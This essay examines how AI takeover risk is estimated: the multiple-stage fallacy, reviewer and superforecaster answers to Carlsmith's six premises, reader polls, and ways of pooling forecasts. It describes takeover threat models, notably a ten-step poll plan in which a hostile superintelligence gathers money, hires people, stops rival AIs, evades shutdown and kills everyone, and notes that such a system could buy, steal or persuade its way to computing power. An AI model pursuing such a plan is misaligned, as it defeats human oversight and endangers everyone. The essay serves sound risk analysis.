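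Critics object that people may take "probable" to mean "plausible", and some later experiments reduced the error by asking how many of 100 women like Linda would fit each description. The objection applies less to the forecasting results, because respondents chose percentages and none of them compared the two versions. Asking for percentages doesn't reliably prevent the error, either. In another version of the heart-attack question, 65% of students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men of any age who had had one.

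Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are together, and that the higher conditional probability then influences their answer about both. Unlike a single question about a detailed takeover story, a poll about steps avoids part of this problem, because it asks for the conditional probabilities directly and multiplying them can never give a total higher than any one step.

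A step poll can still produce too high an estimate if the story makes the individual steps seem too likely. Tversky and Kahneman cite their earlier work, in which a strong causal link distorted people's judgements of conditional probability. They also warn that scenarios make an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps seem more probable than an equally probable one that could happen in many unlikely ways. A respondent who has read a persuasive account of how dangerous systems lead to deployment, damage and disempowerment may find each stage natural. There may be many ways for the sequence to fail, but each may be dull and improbable, so few come to mind.

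This makes it hard to interpret a direct estimate that is higher than the same person's multiplied one, as with the superforecasters who answered Carlsmith's premises. The person may have underestimated the steps, but the story may also have inflated the direct estimate.

### Whether splitting improves accuracy

*Yudkowsky, like Tversky and Kahneman, describes errors that people can make, but neither argument shows which method is more accurate.* Some experiments compare forecasts made with and without splitting, but mostly for a different kind of problem. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) reviews studies of time series, such as monthly sales figures. In 1990, Edmundson developed a program that guided people to identify the long-term trend and the seasonal pattern before forecasting. Their forecasts were significantly better than unstructured ones and about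 as good as those of statistical methods. Marmier and Cheikhrouhou (2010) improved on purely statistical forecasts by having experts sort the effects of special events into categories, such as temporary disturbances and changes of trend.

These results support splitting when forecasters can look for each component in plenty of past data. They provide little evidence about splitting a chain of unprecedented events, where forecasters have to answer each question by imagining that the earlier events have happened.

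Kaufman drew a closer parallel with businesses, which often estimate what share of people will complete a process, such as buying something from a website, by multiplying the shares who get through each stage. He wrote that this works much better than guessing the overall rate, though he gave no data. But a business can measure how many visitors pass each stage and correct its estimates, which nobody can do for a takeover. In the discussion of his reply, a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalled that the top forecasters used the method all the time. Their record suggests that forecasters can multiply steps and still be accurate, but they might have done as well without the method.

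A better test would use chains of events that finish within a year or two, such as a bill that must pass a committee and both chambers of a parliament, then survive a court challenge. Researchers could randomly assign forecasters to estimate the probability of either the whole outcome or each step, and score both groups once the results were known. They could also split the same event into different numbers of steps. If Yudkowsky is right, the multiplied forecasts should fall as the number of steps grows, and should be lower than the rate at which such events happen.

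## What reviewers and superforecasters said about Carlsmith's six premises

Between 2021 and the summer of 2023, two groups estimated probabilities for Carlsmith's six premises. Open Philanthropy invited researchers to review his report, and Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, later asked its forecasters nearly the same questions. Many of these people answered before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Members of both groups may think differently now.

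### The invited reviewers

In *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), Carlsmith published the answers of 12 reviewers, adding the last in July 2023. Four are philosophers: Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace. The others include Soares, Lifland, Nanda, an anonymous academic computer scientist and an anonymous software engineer on an AI research team. An academic economist also wrote a review but didn't want it published.

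*Alignment report reviewer questions* (Aschenbrenner, 2021) is one reviewer's completed questionnaire. Reviewers read the report and then answered 20 questions, which asked for a probability for each premise and one for the whole argument. A footnote explained subjective probability in terms of bets. For example, someone who thinks an event is less than 10% likely would rather bet on a ten-sided die landing on 1 than on the event.

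| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Lowest reviewer | Median reviewer | Highest reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible by 2070 | 65% | 10% | 70% | over 99% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 20% | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build | 40% | 0.1% | 57.5% | 80% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 10% | 65% | 95% |
| 5. Nearly all of humanity disempowered | 40% | under 1% | 50% | 95% |
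| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | under 0.1% | 85% | 98% |
| Overall | 5% | 0.00002% | about 3% | over 77% |

The rows for premises 2 to 6 exclude Soares because he answered the three-premise version. Two other reviewers each skipped one premise. The highest overall estimate is almost four million times the lowest, but the middle six estimates are between 0.5% and 12%.

Thorstad gave the lowest estimate. He assigned 0.1% to premise 3 and 0.5% to premise 5, and wanted a fuller argument for "instrumental convergence", the claim that agents with very different goals would have reason to seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Thorstad (2026) develops this objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, arguing that the case for catastrophe needs a strong version of the claim and that none of the leading defences establishes that version.

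All the reviewers had seen Carlsmith's numbers in his report before giving their own, and the questionnaire listed all six again immediately before asking for an overall probability. Four of the 11 reviewers who answered premise 2 gave exactly his 80%. Some of them may have reached that round number independently, but Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that he would "accept" Carlsmith's 65% for premise 4, which was also the reviewers' median. That the median reviewer agreed with Carlsmith on these two premises is therefore weak evidence that he was right.

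### Why Aschenbrenner gave 0.5%

Aschenbrenner, who described himself as "less steeped in the AI debate", also accepted Carlsmith's figures for premises 2 and 3. He lowered three others: feasibility by 2070 from 65% to 25%, disempowerment from 40% to 20%, and catastrophe from 95% to 50%. Those changes reduce the overall probability from 5.1% to 0.5%. If he had kept Carlsmith's figure for feasibility, it would have been about 1.3%.

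On disempowerment, he argued that the many powerful actors and AI systems already in the world would restrain a dangerous system, much as rivals now restrain China, and competition and regulation restrain Amazon. He added that if people lost control of a system, governments could stop shipments of computer chips and bomb its data centres. He thought a takeover would require many different systems, including those of opposing armies, to seem harmless for years and then fail in the same way.

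Aschenbrenner's questionnaire also contains Carlsmith's replies. He wrote that competition among AI systems would not necessarily protect people, since chimpanzees are powerless against humans even though humans constantly compete with one another and no single human has taken over the world. He expected many systems to be unsafe at once because, if nobody has worked out how to build safe APS systems, everyone who builds one will build an unsafe one. He also doubted that governments could cut off a rogue system's computing power. Training uses most of the computing, so a finished system could be dangerous with a small share of the world's supply, which it might buy, steal or persuade people to provide.

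Aschenbrenner doubted premise 6 because he thought people would fight hard against a system with terrible goals, so any system that did take over would probably be only slightly misaligned. His example was a system that maximises economic output, properly understood, but neglects opera. He also thought AI systems might have better values than humans. Carlsmith replied that if the first five premises were true, people would probably have wanted to stop the takeover and failed.

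Aschenbrenner may also have done some double counting. He explained that his 20% for premise 5 mostly covered catastrophic disempowerment, not the milder kind. If it covered only catastrophic disempowerment, premise 6 would be true by definition and his total would be 1%, twice what he reported. He noticed this problem and wrote that his views no longer fitted Carlsmith's steps very well at that point.

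### Why Kokotajlo gave 65%

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, gave the premises 77%, 90%, 75%, 90%, 95% and 98%. He disagreed with Aschenbrenner most about premise 5, which he put at 95% and Aschenbrenner at 20%. He thought much of the optimism about AI depends on "warning shots", smaller accidents that alarm people in time. He saw many ways suitable warnings might never come, and doubted society would respond adequately if they did.

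Kokotajlo's answers multiply to 44%, but he put the overall probability at 65%. In the comments on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he attributed the gap partly to the multiple-stage fallacy. Garfinkel, another reviewer, was surprised that his answers multiplied to only 0.4%, as he would have predicted "closer to a couple percent". He thought the number of steps might have pushed his estimate down, even if the argument does need them all. Carlsmith replied that he was sympathetic to this concern and was thinking about how to deal with it.

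Kokotajlo and Carlsmith also disagreed about when APS systems would arrive. Kokotajlo gave about a 50% chance that they would be feasible by 2030, because developers were rapidly increasing their spending on computing and models kept improving as they got larger. Carlsmith gave 20%. Kokotajlo thought the difference hardly mattered for practical decisions, but Carlsmith thought it could, especially if an early arrival made the risk much higher. Little of this disagreement shows in their answers to premise 1, 77% and 65%, because its deadline is 2070.

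### Good Judgment's project

Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer, gave Good Judgment a $231,000 contract to have superforecasters review his report. The FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had started the project in 2022, and Open Philanthropy took over the funding when FTX collapsed. The result gives no reason to suspect that his employer's funding biased the review in his favour.

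Good Judgment recruited 21 superforecasters, ten of whom it classed as AI experts. They worked alone on a questionnaire much like the reviewers', and Good Judgment collected their answers in September 2022. It then posted the questions on a platform where they could work as a team, challenge one another and change their forecasts. Other superforecasters joined at this stage. Good Judgment reopened the questions for a final round in May 2023 and took the median of everyone's latest forecast.

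*Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith 2023) reported the results, with the individual figures corrected in two places. One forecaster had answered every question twice, using two definitions of "strategic awareness", and Carlsmith averaged the answers. Another was recorded as giving 0.01% on several questions, but in the written review had put things like "less than .5%" or given no number.

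| | Carlsmith, April 2021 | Superforecasters alone, September 2022 | Superforecasters, final round, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible by 2070 | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Safe ones much harder to build | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
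| Product of the column | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Overall answer (median for superforecasters) | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

Between the two rounds, the product of the medians fell from 0.9% to 0.2%, while the median overall answer rose from 0.3% to 1%. These figures can move in opposite directions because each median can come from a different person, so the product of the medians may not match anyone's own estimate. Because new forecasters had joined, the changes don't measure the effect of the discussion. The final round also came after the release of ChatGPT and the more capable GPT-4, which may help explain why the feasibility estimate rose from 67.5% to 80%.

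### Whether multiplying had lowered the estimates

The superforecasters' questionnaire included a question that the invited reviewers hadn't seen. After a description of the multiple-stage fallacy, forecasters were asked whether the product of their answers differed significantly from their direct estimate of the probability that all six premises would lead to catastrophe by 2070, and if so, in which direction.

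For 17 of the 21 forecasters, the September 2022 figures can be used to compare the overall probability with the product of the forecaster's six answers. The two match for 13 forecasters, allowing for rounding. Three gave an overall probability higher than the product, and one gave a lower one.

| Forecaster | Product of the six answers | Overall answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI expert 4 | 0.007% | 5% |
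| AI expert 9 | 0.4% | 15% |
| Non-expert 1 | 2.8% | 5% |
| Non-expert 6 | 16% | 12% |

The 13 matches are weak evidence against the multiple-stage fallacy, because those forecasters probably got their overall figure by multiplying their estimates for the steps. A figure calculated that way would match the product even if those estimates were wrong.

The two largest gaps may come from forecasters misreading the questions, a simpler explanation than hesitation about high probabilities. AI expert 4 gave 7%, 5% and 6% for the last three premises and 5% overall. These numbers make little sense as conditional probabilities but good sense as the chance of each event happening at all. AI expert 9's answers of 40%, 15% and 10%, followed by 15% overall, could have the same explanation. Multiplying such answers counts the early uncertainties again at every later step, so the product is far too low.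 Organisers could catch this mistake by showing each respondent the product and asking about any large difference from their overall estimate before accepting the answers.

In the final round, the median direct estimate of the overall probability was 1%, five times the product of the median estimates for the six premises. Critics of multiplying the probabilities would predict a gap in this direction, but a gap between group medians doesn't show that any individual underestimated the probabilities of the premises.

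### AGI by 2070 and catastrophe by 2200

The superforecasters also answered four questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. Their final medians were a 12% chance of AGI by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. If AGI existed by 2070, they gave a 6% chance that losing control of it would cause extinction or drastically curtail humanity's potential by 2200.

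The median estimates of 40% for AGI by 2070 and 80% for APS systems by the same date are compatible because the bar for APS systems is lower. A system that excelled at hacking and military strategy but could not run a school could count as APS but not as AGI. If every AGI is also an APS system, the two medians imply that half of the futures with APS systems by 2070 also contain AGI by then. Carlsmith accepted that the figures are compatible but questioned whether the definitions differ enough to justify such a large gap.

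Other forecasts suggest that definitions can matter this much. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, superforecasters in FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) gave a 50% chance of "advanced AI" by 2060. They gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, under a demanding definition that included AI systems cheap and capable enough to replace human labour entirely.

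The 6% assumes that AGI arrives by 2070, so it must be multiplied by the 40% chance of that before it can be compared with the 1%. The result is 2.4%, the probability that AGI arrives by 2070 and causes a catastrophe by 2200. The difference of 1.4 percentage points has two obvious sources. The later deadline allows another 130 years for a catastrophe, which matters a great deal if AGI arrives in the 2060s. The AGI question also covers any loss of control, including cases in which one of Carlsmith's premises is false, such as a catastrophe without strong incentives to build the system.

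These differences are enough to make the answers consistent, but the forecasters may not have had them in mind. They might also have given a higher answer to the second question because it asked about catastrophe in one step. To separate the explanations, organisers could ask the same people to estimate directly the probability of catastrophe from APS systems by 2070 and by 2200, changing only the date in the question.

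### Disagreement over the last three premises

The superforecasters thought it about twice as likely as Carlsmith did that people would be able to build APS systems, have strong reasons to, and find safe ones much harder to build. Their final medians for these three premises (1 to 3) multiply to 42%, and his figures to 21%. For premises 4 to 6, their medians multiply to 0.5%, about a fiftieth of the 25% from his figures.

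Disempowerment accounts for the largest part of this difference, since Carlsmith's 40% is eight times the superforecasters' 5%. His figures for damage and catastrophe are each about two and a half times theirs. The invited reviewers' medians for damage and disempowerment, 65% and 50%, were much closer to Carlsmith's. Neither group was a random sample, so the difference between their estimates may reflect who agreed to take part as well as what each group knew.

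Premise 6 is partly a value judgement, and *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* mentions several reasons someone might reject it. Intelligent systems might converge on good goals, or the systems that took over might be conscious and live happy lives. Carlsmith thought the "intrinsic rightness" of certain goals was a bad reason to expect such convergence. He also allowed that sharing power with AI systems might eventually be right, provided people chose to.

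The superforecasters' private answers to this premise fall into two clusters. Of the 20 who gave a usable number, nine said 95% or more and seven said 20% or less. The median was 20% among those classed as AI experts and 96.5% among the others. A single median, such as 76.5% or the final round's 40%, doesn't show this split. Some of the low answers probably aren't value judgements. AI expert 4, who gave 6%, may have been answering a different question, and Carlsmith's summary notes a possible misreading by the anonymous computer scientist, whose answer was far below 0.1%.

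Carlsmith's figures give 5.4% without premise 6, about ten times the 0.5% that the superforecasters' medians give. His estimate is about 25 times theirs when premise 6 is included.

### How much Carlsmith updated

Carlsmith, who had already raised his overall estimate above 10%, wrote that the superforecasters' results had changed his view only a little. Their written arguments, most of which are public, had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how much to trust their forecasts of distant events without good arguments to support them. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people considered the risk lower than he did. He saw even less reason to defer to the superforecasters on premise 6, because being good at forecasting doesn't make someone good at ethics.

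Carlsmith did accept that the superforecasters' results should affect his estimate. If high estimates from them would have made him more worried, low ones should make him less worried. The size of the change depends on what he had expected. Suppose someone's estimate is 10% and they think it 80% likely that the forecasters will come out lower. If higher answers would have raised their estimate to 14%, lower answers should reduce it to 9%, since 80% of 9% plus 20% of 14% is 10%. Carlsmith thought he would have predicted low answers, which justifies a small update of this kind. A larger update would be justified if he had underestimated how low the answers would be.

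One reason to defer more to the superforecasters is that most of them came from outside the circle of worried colleagues whose influence Carlsmith had warned about. A commenter on Carlsmith's post thought the results deserved far more attention because they were a largely independent check on what most of the big effective altruism organisations believed about the best use of their resources.

Carlsmith also raised a point that weakens his first reason for keeping his estimates. People who agree on which considerations matter may still weigh them differently, and good forecasters' greatest advantage may be in how they weigh them. This skill is hard to convey in writing, so someone could read all the reviews, find no new argument, and still have reason to move towards the forecasters' numbers.

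Carlsmith said superforecasters gave lower probabilities than he did "even after engaging in some depth with the arguments", citing both Good Judgment's project and FRI's tournament. A tournament participant disagreed, recalling that most of the superforecasters there had not engaged deeply and that the participant's own group had barely argued. The objection applies less to Good Judgment's project, in which forecasters reviewed one report and 17 of the 21 allowed their reviews to be published.

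Deferring to the superforecasters would change Carlsmith's estimate much more on some premises than on others. Replacing only his figure for premise 6 with their 40% would lower his original 5.1% to 2.2%, while replacing only his figure for premise 5 with their 5% would lower it to 0.6%. His argument about ethics gives him no reason to disregard their answer to premise 5, because that premise is a factual prediction about whether people could contain AI systems that were already doing enormous damage.

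## What open polls of informed readers show

Open Philanthropy chose the people who reviewed Carlsmith's report, and Good Judgment recruited from its own superforecasters. Bloggers and forum members have run cheaper polls that any reader could answer. The respondents chose to take part and mostly already know something about AI risk, so their answers don't represent the public or AI researchers. But the polls can show which steps informed people doubt and give some idea of whether people answer conditional questions as the organiser intended.

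### A ten-step poll on Twitter

In 2023, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked his Twitter followers whether a superintelligence that wanted to kill everyone could do so by ordinary means. He asked them to assume that it was already loose on the internet, was smarter and much faster than humans, and could copy itself onto other computers. To answer common objections in advance, he also asked them to assume that it couldn't make itself more intelligent or invent anything fundamentally new, such as nanotechnology.

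He then set out a deliberately simple plan in ten steps and ran a separate poll on each. Respondents could say that, if the earlier steps had worked, this one would work (over 90%), probably would (50% to 90%) or probably wouldn't (under 50%). They could also choose just to see the results.

| Step in the AI's plan | How people answered |
|---|---|
| 1. Get more resources, including a lot of money | Few doubts |
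| 2. Get people to do what it wants, for money or otherwise | Even fewer doubts |
| 3. Accomplish things in the world | About the same as step 1 |
| 4. Stop other superintelligent AIs from existing | 48.6% expected failure, 43.7% success |
| 5. Accumulate more power | Clearly more doubts than in steps 1 to 3 |
| 6. Repeat steps 1 to 5 as needed | Another sharp rise in doubts |
| 7. People notice, but don't shut down the internet and ban computers | Roughly 30% expected failure |
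| 8. Have its human followers take control | A modest majority expected success |
| 9. Automate infrastructure and do anything else it wants | Roughly 30% expected failure |
| 10. Kill everyone | About a third expected failure |

Mowshowitz thought the fourth step was the important one, because rival superintelligent systems, if they exist, can fight back. Once the AI has stopped them, it can take as long as it likes over the remaining steps. He was pleased that more people objected to this step than to any other, but puzzled that so many also objected to later ones.

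Some people told him that copies of the AI might fail to cooperate, or that societies have ways of stopping anyone from becoming too powerful. Others argued that if humans could seize power by such methods, somebody would already have done it. He replied that governments and companies function with much worse coordination than identical copies of a fast-thinking system would have, and that human leaders die, get tired and can only be in one place at a time. He didn't expect people to shut the system down, because many would be making money from it and there would be no central machine to switch off.

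In the last poll, which was about the plan as a whole, 34.1% of respondents thought the AI was more likely to succeed than fail, 49.1% thought the opposite, and the other 16.8% presumably only viewed the results. These shares don't determine the average probability that respondents gave the plan. Among those who gave an opinion, 41% put its chance of success above one half and 59% put it below, so their average could be anywhere from about 20% to about 70%. Even an exact average would not be an estimate of overall takeover risk, because the scenario starts after someone has built a hostile superintelligence and lost control of it.

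The plan also continues after the takeover, which is complete by step 8. A respondent who thought some people would survive in caves or bunkers could reject step 10 and still expect AI to control the future. Mowshowitz wrote that a few survivors would make little difference, since humanity could never recover.

He found faults in his own wording too. Some people may have rejected step 9 because they thought the ban on new inventions also ruled out the machines needed for automation. He also worried that his concessions to sceptics had made the AI seem weaker than it would be, so that people imagined a film in which the human underdogs find a way to win. If so, the restrictions may have lowered the answers even on steps where the AI didn't need new technology.

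### Whether respondents assumed the earlier steps

Mowshowitz expected few people to doubt step 3 if they really assumed that the AI had already made money and hired workers. When the result was about the same as for step 1, he concluded that a poll like this can't produce real conditional probabilities. He thought people were either rejecting the idea that an AI could do anything on its own or imagining a world that already had many other superintelligent systems.

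Similar totals for two steps don't prove him right, though he may be. A person could believe that an AI would easily make money online and still doubt that it could manage a large human workforce. If mostly different people doubted steps 1 and 3, both groups might have followed the instructions perfectly.

The totals don't show how much the groups rejecting each step overlapped. Suppose 100 people answer all ten polls and 30 of them reject each step. The same 30 people might reject every step, and the other 70 accept the whole list. Or each of the 100 might reject three steps, with the rejections spread evenly, and nobody accepts the whole list. In both cases, every poll shows 70% in favour and 30% against. If people's answers to different steps were unrelated, about 3% would accept all ten (0.7^10).

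Mowshowitz inferred from the poll on the whole plan that people's answers about the individual steps were highly correlated, and that mostly the same 30% of people had rejected each of the last five steps. Anyone who thinks a necessary step will probably fail should also think the plan will probably fail, so the 34.1% who favoured the AI in that poll should have accepted every step. That is far more people than would have accepted every step if the answers were unrelated.

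This is a reasonable guess, but it assumes that people answered consistently, which is also in doubt. The answer bands make inconsistency easy. Someone who says "probably" to all ten steps, meaning less than 90% for each, has given the plan at most a 35% chance, but may still feel that it will probably work. Someone who thinks the plan is more likely than not to work can consistently say "probably" to at most six steps, and only if they are practically certain of the other four. Because each step had its own poll, people could also vote on some steps and skip others.

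The correlation wouldn't show that people had ignored the conditions either. The same is true of the reviewers of Carlsmith's report, whose answers to different premises also tended to rise and fall together. A person who gives each of the ten steps less than a 50% chance has given the whole plan less than about 0.1% (0.5^10). That might reflect a considered opinion that an AI would struggle at everything, or a single doubt about the premise counted ten times.

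Doubt about the step involving rival systems could explain nearly all the doubt about the plan, since 48.6% expected that step to fail and 49.1% expected the whole plan to fail. If these were largely the same people, doubts about later steps added very little, however common they were. Mowshowitz also concluded that only this step was an important point of disagreement on its own, and that arguing about the details of the others was mostly a waste of effort. He thought it better to discuss general questions, such as how much an advantage in intelligence is worth.

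An organiser could test whether respondents take the conditions into account by randomly dividing them into two groups. One group would estimate the chance that the AI could take control, with no mention of earlier steps. The other would make the same estimate after reading that the AI had already made a fortune, hired thousands of people and stopped its rivals. If both groups gave the same answers, the condition would have had no effect on them. Organisers could also first ask whether respondents accept the premise of a system smarter than any human, to separate doubts about the premise from doubts about a particular step.

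### Polls that keep each person's answers together

A much larger reader poll did publish individual answers. Scott Alexander's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016) covers about 3,000 readers of his blog Slate Star Codex. Each read one of four essays on AI risk or an unrelated control essay. They then rated several claims from 1 to 10, and about half had also rated them before reading.

| How likely is it that … | Average before | Average after |
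|---|---|---|
| people will invent human-level AI before 2100? | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| human-level AI will become superintelligent within 30 years? | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| human-level AI will become superintelligent within one year? | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| a superintelligent AI would turn hostile? | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| a hostile superintelligence would defeat humans? | 6.8 | 7.1 |

Alexander saw human-level AI this century and a very fast rise to superintelligence as the "weak links", though he noted that the case for worrying doesn't strictly require either. His readers had fewer doubts that a hostile superintelligence would win, a question Mowshowitz later split into ten steps.

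These ratings aren't probabilities. Treating 5.9 as 59%, and multiplying it by the ratings for superintelligence within 30 years, hostility and defeat converted the same way, would give a 21% risk. But the lowest possible rating is 1, so under this conversion no respondent could give any step less than a 10% chance.

The experiment also suggests why answers to different steps might rise together. The essays concentrated on different parts of the argument, but none was clearly better than the others at persuading people of any particular step. Alexander wondered whether people who became more worried in general had raised their ratings for every step, but he thought the data were too noisy to tell.

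Because Alexander published individual answers and not just averages, a commenter could spot four people who had given the maximum rating to human-level AI this century, to hostility and to human defeat, but had rated their own concern at only 1 or 2. Other readers suggested two explanations that would make these answers consistent. The four may have expected somebody to prevent the outcome, since one of the questions had asked them to assume that nobody made a special effort to do so. Or they may have seen no point in worrying about something they couldn't change.

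There are other ways to show how one person's answers go together. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, which covers staff at several AI safety organisations and major AI companies, plots each person's pair of answers as a point on a graph. *LessWrong Poll on AGI* used Pol.is, a website that lets anyone add a statement for others to agree or disagree with, and groups people who vote alike. For a chain of steps, a table with one anonymous row per respondent would be enough. Mowshowitz planned to run later polls in a way that let him calculate correlations.

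### Froolow's survey of the six premises

In 2022, a health economist who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as Froolow surveyed people interested in AI risk, using a modified version of Carlsmith's premises. Of the 42 who replied, 14 described themselves as at least marginally expert. Froolow changed the questions to suit an essay competition about the risk from AGI that escapes human control. He removed the requirement that a catastrophe happen by 2070 and asked respondents separately when AGI would be invented. He also added a question about whether somebody would deliberately give an AI a task that led to human extinction, because the competition excluded that kind of disaster.

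People's direct estimates of the risk were close to the result of multiplying their answers for the steps. Froolow's various summaries put the risk very roughly between 10% and 50%, and the simple estimate was 18.7%. (A simulation that combined the same answers differently gave 1.6%.)

If multiplying the steps always pushed estimates far too low, the direct estimates should have been much higher than the multiplied ones. They weren't, but this is fairly weak evidence that it doesn't because, as with the superforecasters, some respondents may have calculated their "direct" estimate from their other answers. The group's two figures can also agree when each person's two estimates don't. If one person gives a direct estimate of 40% and steps that multiply to 10%, and another does the reverse, both averages are 25%.

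The self-described experts differed from the others mainly on whether people could contain an AI that was already misbehaving. They put the chance that people would fail at about three in four, while the non-experts gave roughly even odds. If the two groups had given the same answers to every other question, this difference would have made the experts' overall estimate one and a half times the non-experts'. The two groups largely agreed on how hard it would be to make AI safe.

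Froolow suspected that only people who already found AI very worrying would put in the time to become experts. Fourteen people who chose their own label are also too few for a precise comparison. But the superforecasters also differed most from Carlsmith on nearly the same question, his premise about disempowerment. That makes it more likely that people really disagree about containment, though it doesn't show which side is right.

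Froolow acknowledged several faults in the survey. Only some respondents allowed for the chance that a different catastrophe would come first, which probably made the answers slightly too high on average. Respondents also disagreed about what "alignment" meant. The form accepted only one number per question, so anyone who thought a step was either almost certain or almost impossible, depending on some unknown fact, had to give a number in between. Ten respondents expected AGI in 2070 or later, although the competition assumed that it would arrive by then. Froolow kept their answers after finding no significant difference from the rest, but a fairly large difference could have gone undetected with only ten people.

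Froolow needed to convert probabilities into odds by dividing the chance that something happens by the chance that it doesn't. This is impossible at 100%, because the second number is zero, so Froolow changed every 100% to 99% and every 0% to 1%. Other answers were left alone, which meant that a person who wrote 99.9% counted as more certain than one who wrote 100%. The change probably had little effect on most results, but for a sceptic who thought one step was impossible, it turned a total risk of zero into a positive one.

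### Few answers and different meanings of "doom"

*Quick polls on AGI doom*, a series of polls on the Effective Altruism Forum at the end of December 2025, had even fewer respondents. The first question asked people to choose the mildest outcome they would still call doom. The options ranged from mass suffering and extinction to a future in which everyone became richer but inequality grew. About 80% of the 21 people who answered did not count disempowerment as doom.

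An AI takeover is a kind of disempowerment, so when people state their probability of "doom", they may be leaving out every takeover that doesn't kill large numbers of people. Given that AGI exists, the median chance was 15% for a catastrophe with mass loss of life and 15% for disempowerment without it. For a person who gave both of these answers, the risk of doom would be 15% or 30%, depending on whether "doom" includes disempowerment without mass loss of life.

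The figures are very uncertain. Twelve people answered the question about mass loss of life, and only five to seven answered each of the three after it. Even if five respondents were a random sample of the forum's members, there would be a 1 in 16 chance that the members' true median lay outside the range of the five answers. One reader counted 25 question marks in the polls, which were described as quick, and said that a proper response would take many hours. A poll about a long chain of steps could put people off in the same way.

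### Asking which scenario caused the catastrophe

Instead of asking whether certain steps would lead to a catastrophe, an organiser can assume the catastrophe and ask how it happened. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021) reports the answers of AI safety and governance researchers to a question of this sort. Its organisers wrote to 135 people in August 2020 and received 75 replies, a rate of 56%. Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divided the probability among five scenarios and "other":

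- A single hostile AI system quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
- Several AI systems learn to seek influence, and humans go extinct or permanently lose all influence once the systems are capable enough.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humans permanently lose some of their influence.
- Developments in AI lead to or worsen a war between humans.
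- Somebody deliberately misuses AI outside such a war.

The medians for the five scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. Few respondents found the scenarios about equally likely, even though the medians were similar. Nearly two-thirds gave at least three scenarios 10% or less, and at least one respondent gave each scenario 70% or more. Respondents also weren't confident in their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 (random answers) to 6 (as certain as the odds on a fair die).

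These answers don't measure how likely a catastrophe is. Two researchers could both give the scenario with a single hostile system 20%, even if one thinks the total risk from AI is 1% and the other thinks it is 50%. But the answers help show how much risk a chain of steps might leave out. In the first three scenarios, misaligned AI systems take control of the future, and the median respondent gave these a combined 50%. A researcher who agrees and puts the risk of such a takeover at 5% should put the risk of any existential catastrophe from AI at 10%. The plan in Mowshowitz's poll, in which one system stops all its rivals, resembles only the first scenario.

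The survey is old, and its organisers wrote that they would do many things differently if they ran it again. The scenarios overlapped, for instance, and respondents were told to skip any they had thought about for less than an hour, so different people contributed to different medians. Since first working in the field, 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for the scenario of a single hostile system, but the organisers noted that these people may have come to think something else would happen first.

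It also matters to keep each person's answers together. The organisers got the 50% by adding up each person's answers for the three takeover scenarios and then taking the median of the sums. The separate medians for the scenarios add up to no more than 37.5%. A researcher who gave 70% to one scenario and 5% to each of the others raised the median of the sums, but the separate medians barely reflected the 70%.

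## Combining the group's answers into one figure

A poll about steps produces a table with a row for each respondent and a column for each step. To report a single figure for the group, the organisers must choose a kind of average and whether to multiply the step probabilities together before or after averaging across respondents. Some people put takeover risk near 0% and others near 100%, so these choices can change the result more than tenfold.

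### Mean, median and geometric mean of odds

The mean is the sum of the estimates divided by how many there are, and the median is the estimate in the middle of the sorted list. The geometric mean of odds is less familiar. It works with odds instead of probabilities, so 20% becomes 20/80, or 1 to 4. To pool n people's estimates, an analyst multiplies their odds together, takes the nth root, and turns the result back into a probability:

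Pooled odds = [p₁/(1 − p₁) × p₂/(1 − p₂) × … × pₙ/(1 − pₙ)]^(1/n)

Pooled probability = pooled odds / (1 + pooled odds)

If two people give probabilities of 1% and 10%, their odds are 1 to 99 and 1 to 9. The geometric mean of those odds is about 1 to 30, which is a probability of 3.2%, while the arithmetic mean of the two probabilities is 5.5%.

The mean is exactly right if one respondent has the correct probability and nobody can tell which one. The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the mean on this ground and points out that the geometric mean of odds can produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. In its example, exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25%. The mean for each event is one third, so the total is 100%. The geometric mean of odds gives each event 32.5%, so the total is about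 97%. One reader suggested scaling the figures up to 100%, but then the group's answer about one event would depend on whether anybody had asked about the other two.

A few wild answers can't move the median far. If nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth person says 1 in 10, the mean is about 1 in 100, but the median is still 1 in 100 million. The drawback is that a large minority may not move it either. If 51 people in 100 say 1% and the other 49 say 90%, the median is 1%.

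The geometric mean of odds works well when the people with extreme answers know more than the rest. One reader of the post simulated an event whose outcome gradually became clearer, with experts who each checked on it at a random moment. Those who checked later had more information and tended to give more extreme answers, and the geometric mean of odds beat the mean. If everyone agrees that some discovery doubles the odds, the geometric mean of odds doubles too, so the analyst gets the same result whether they pool the estimates before or after the discovery.

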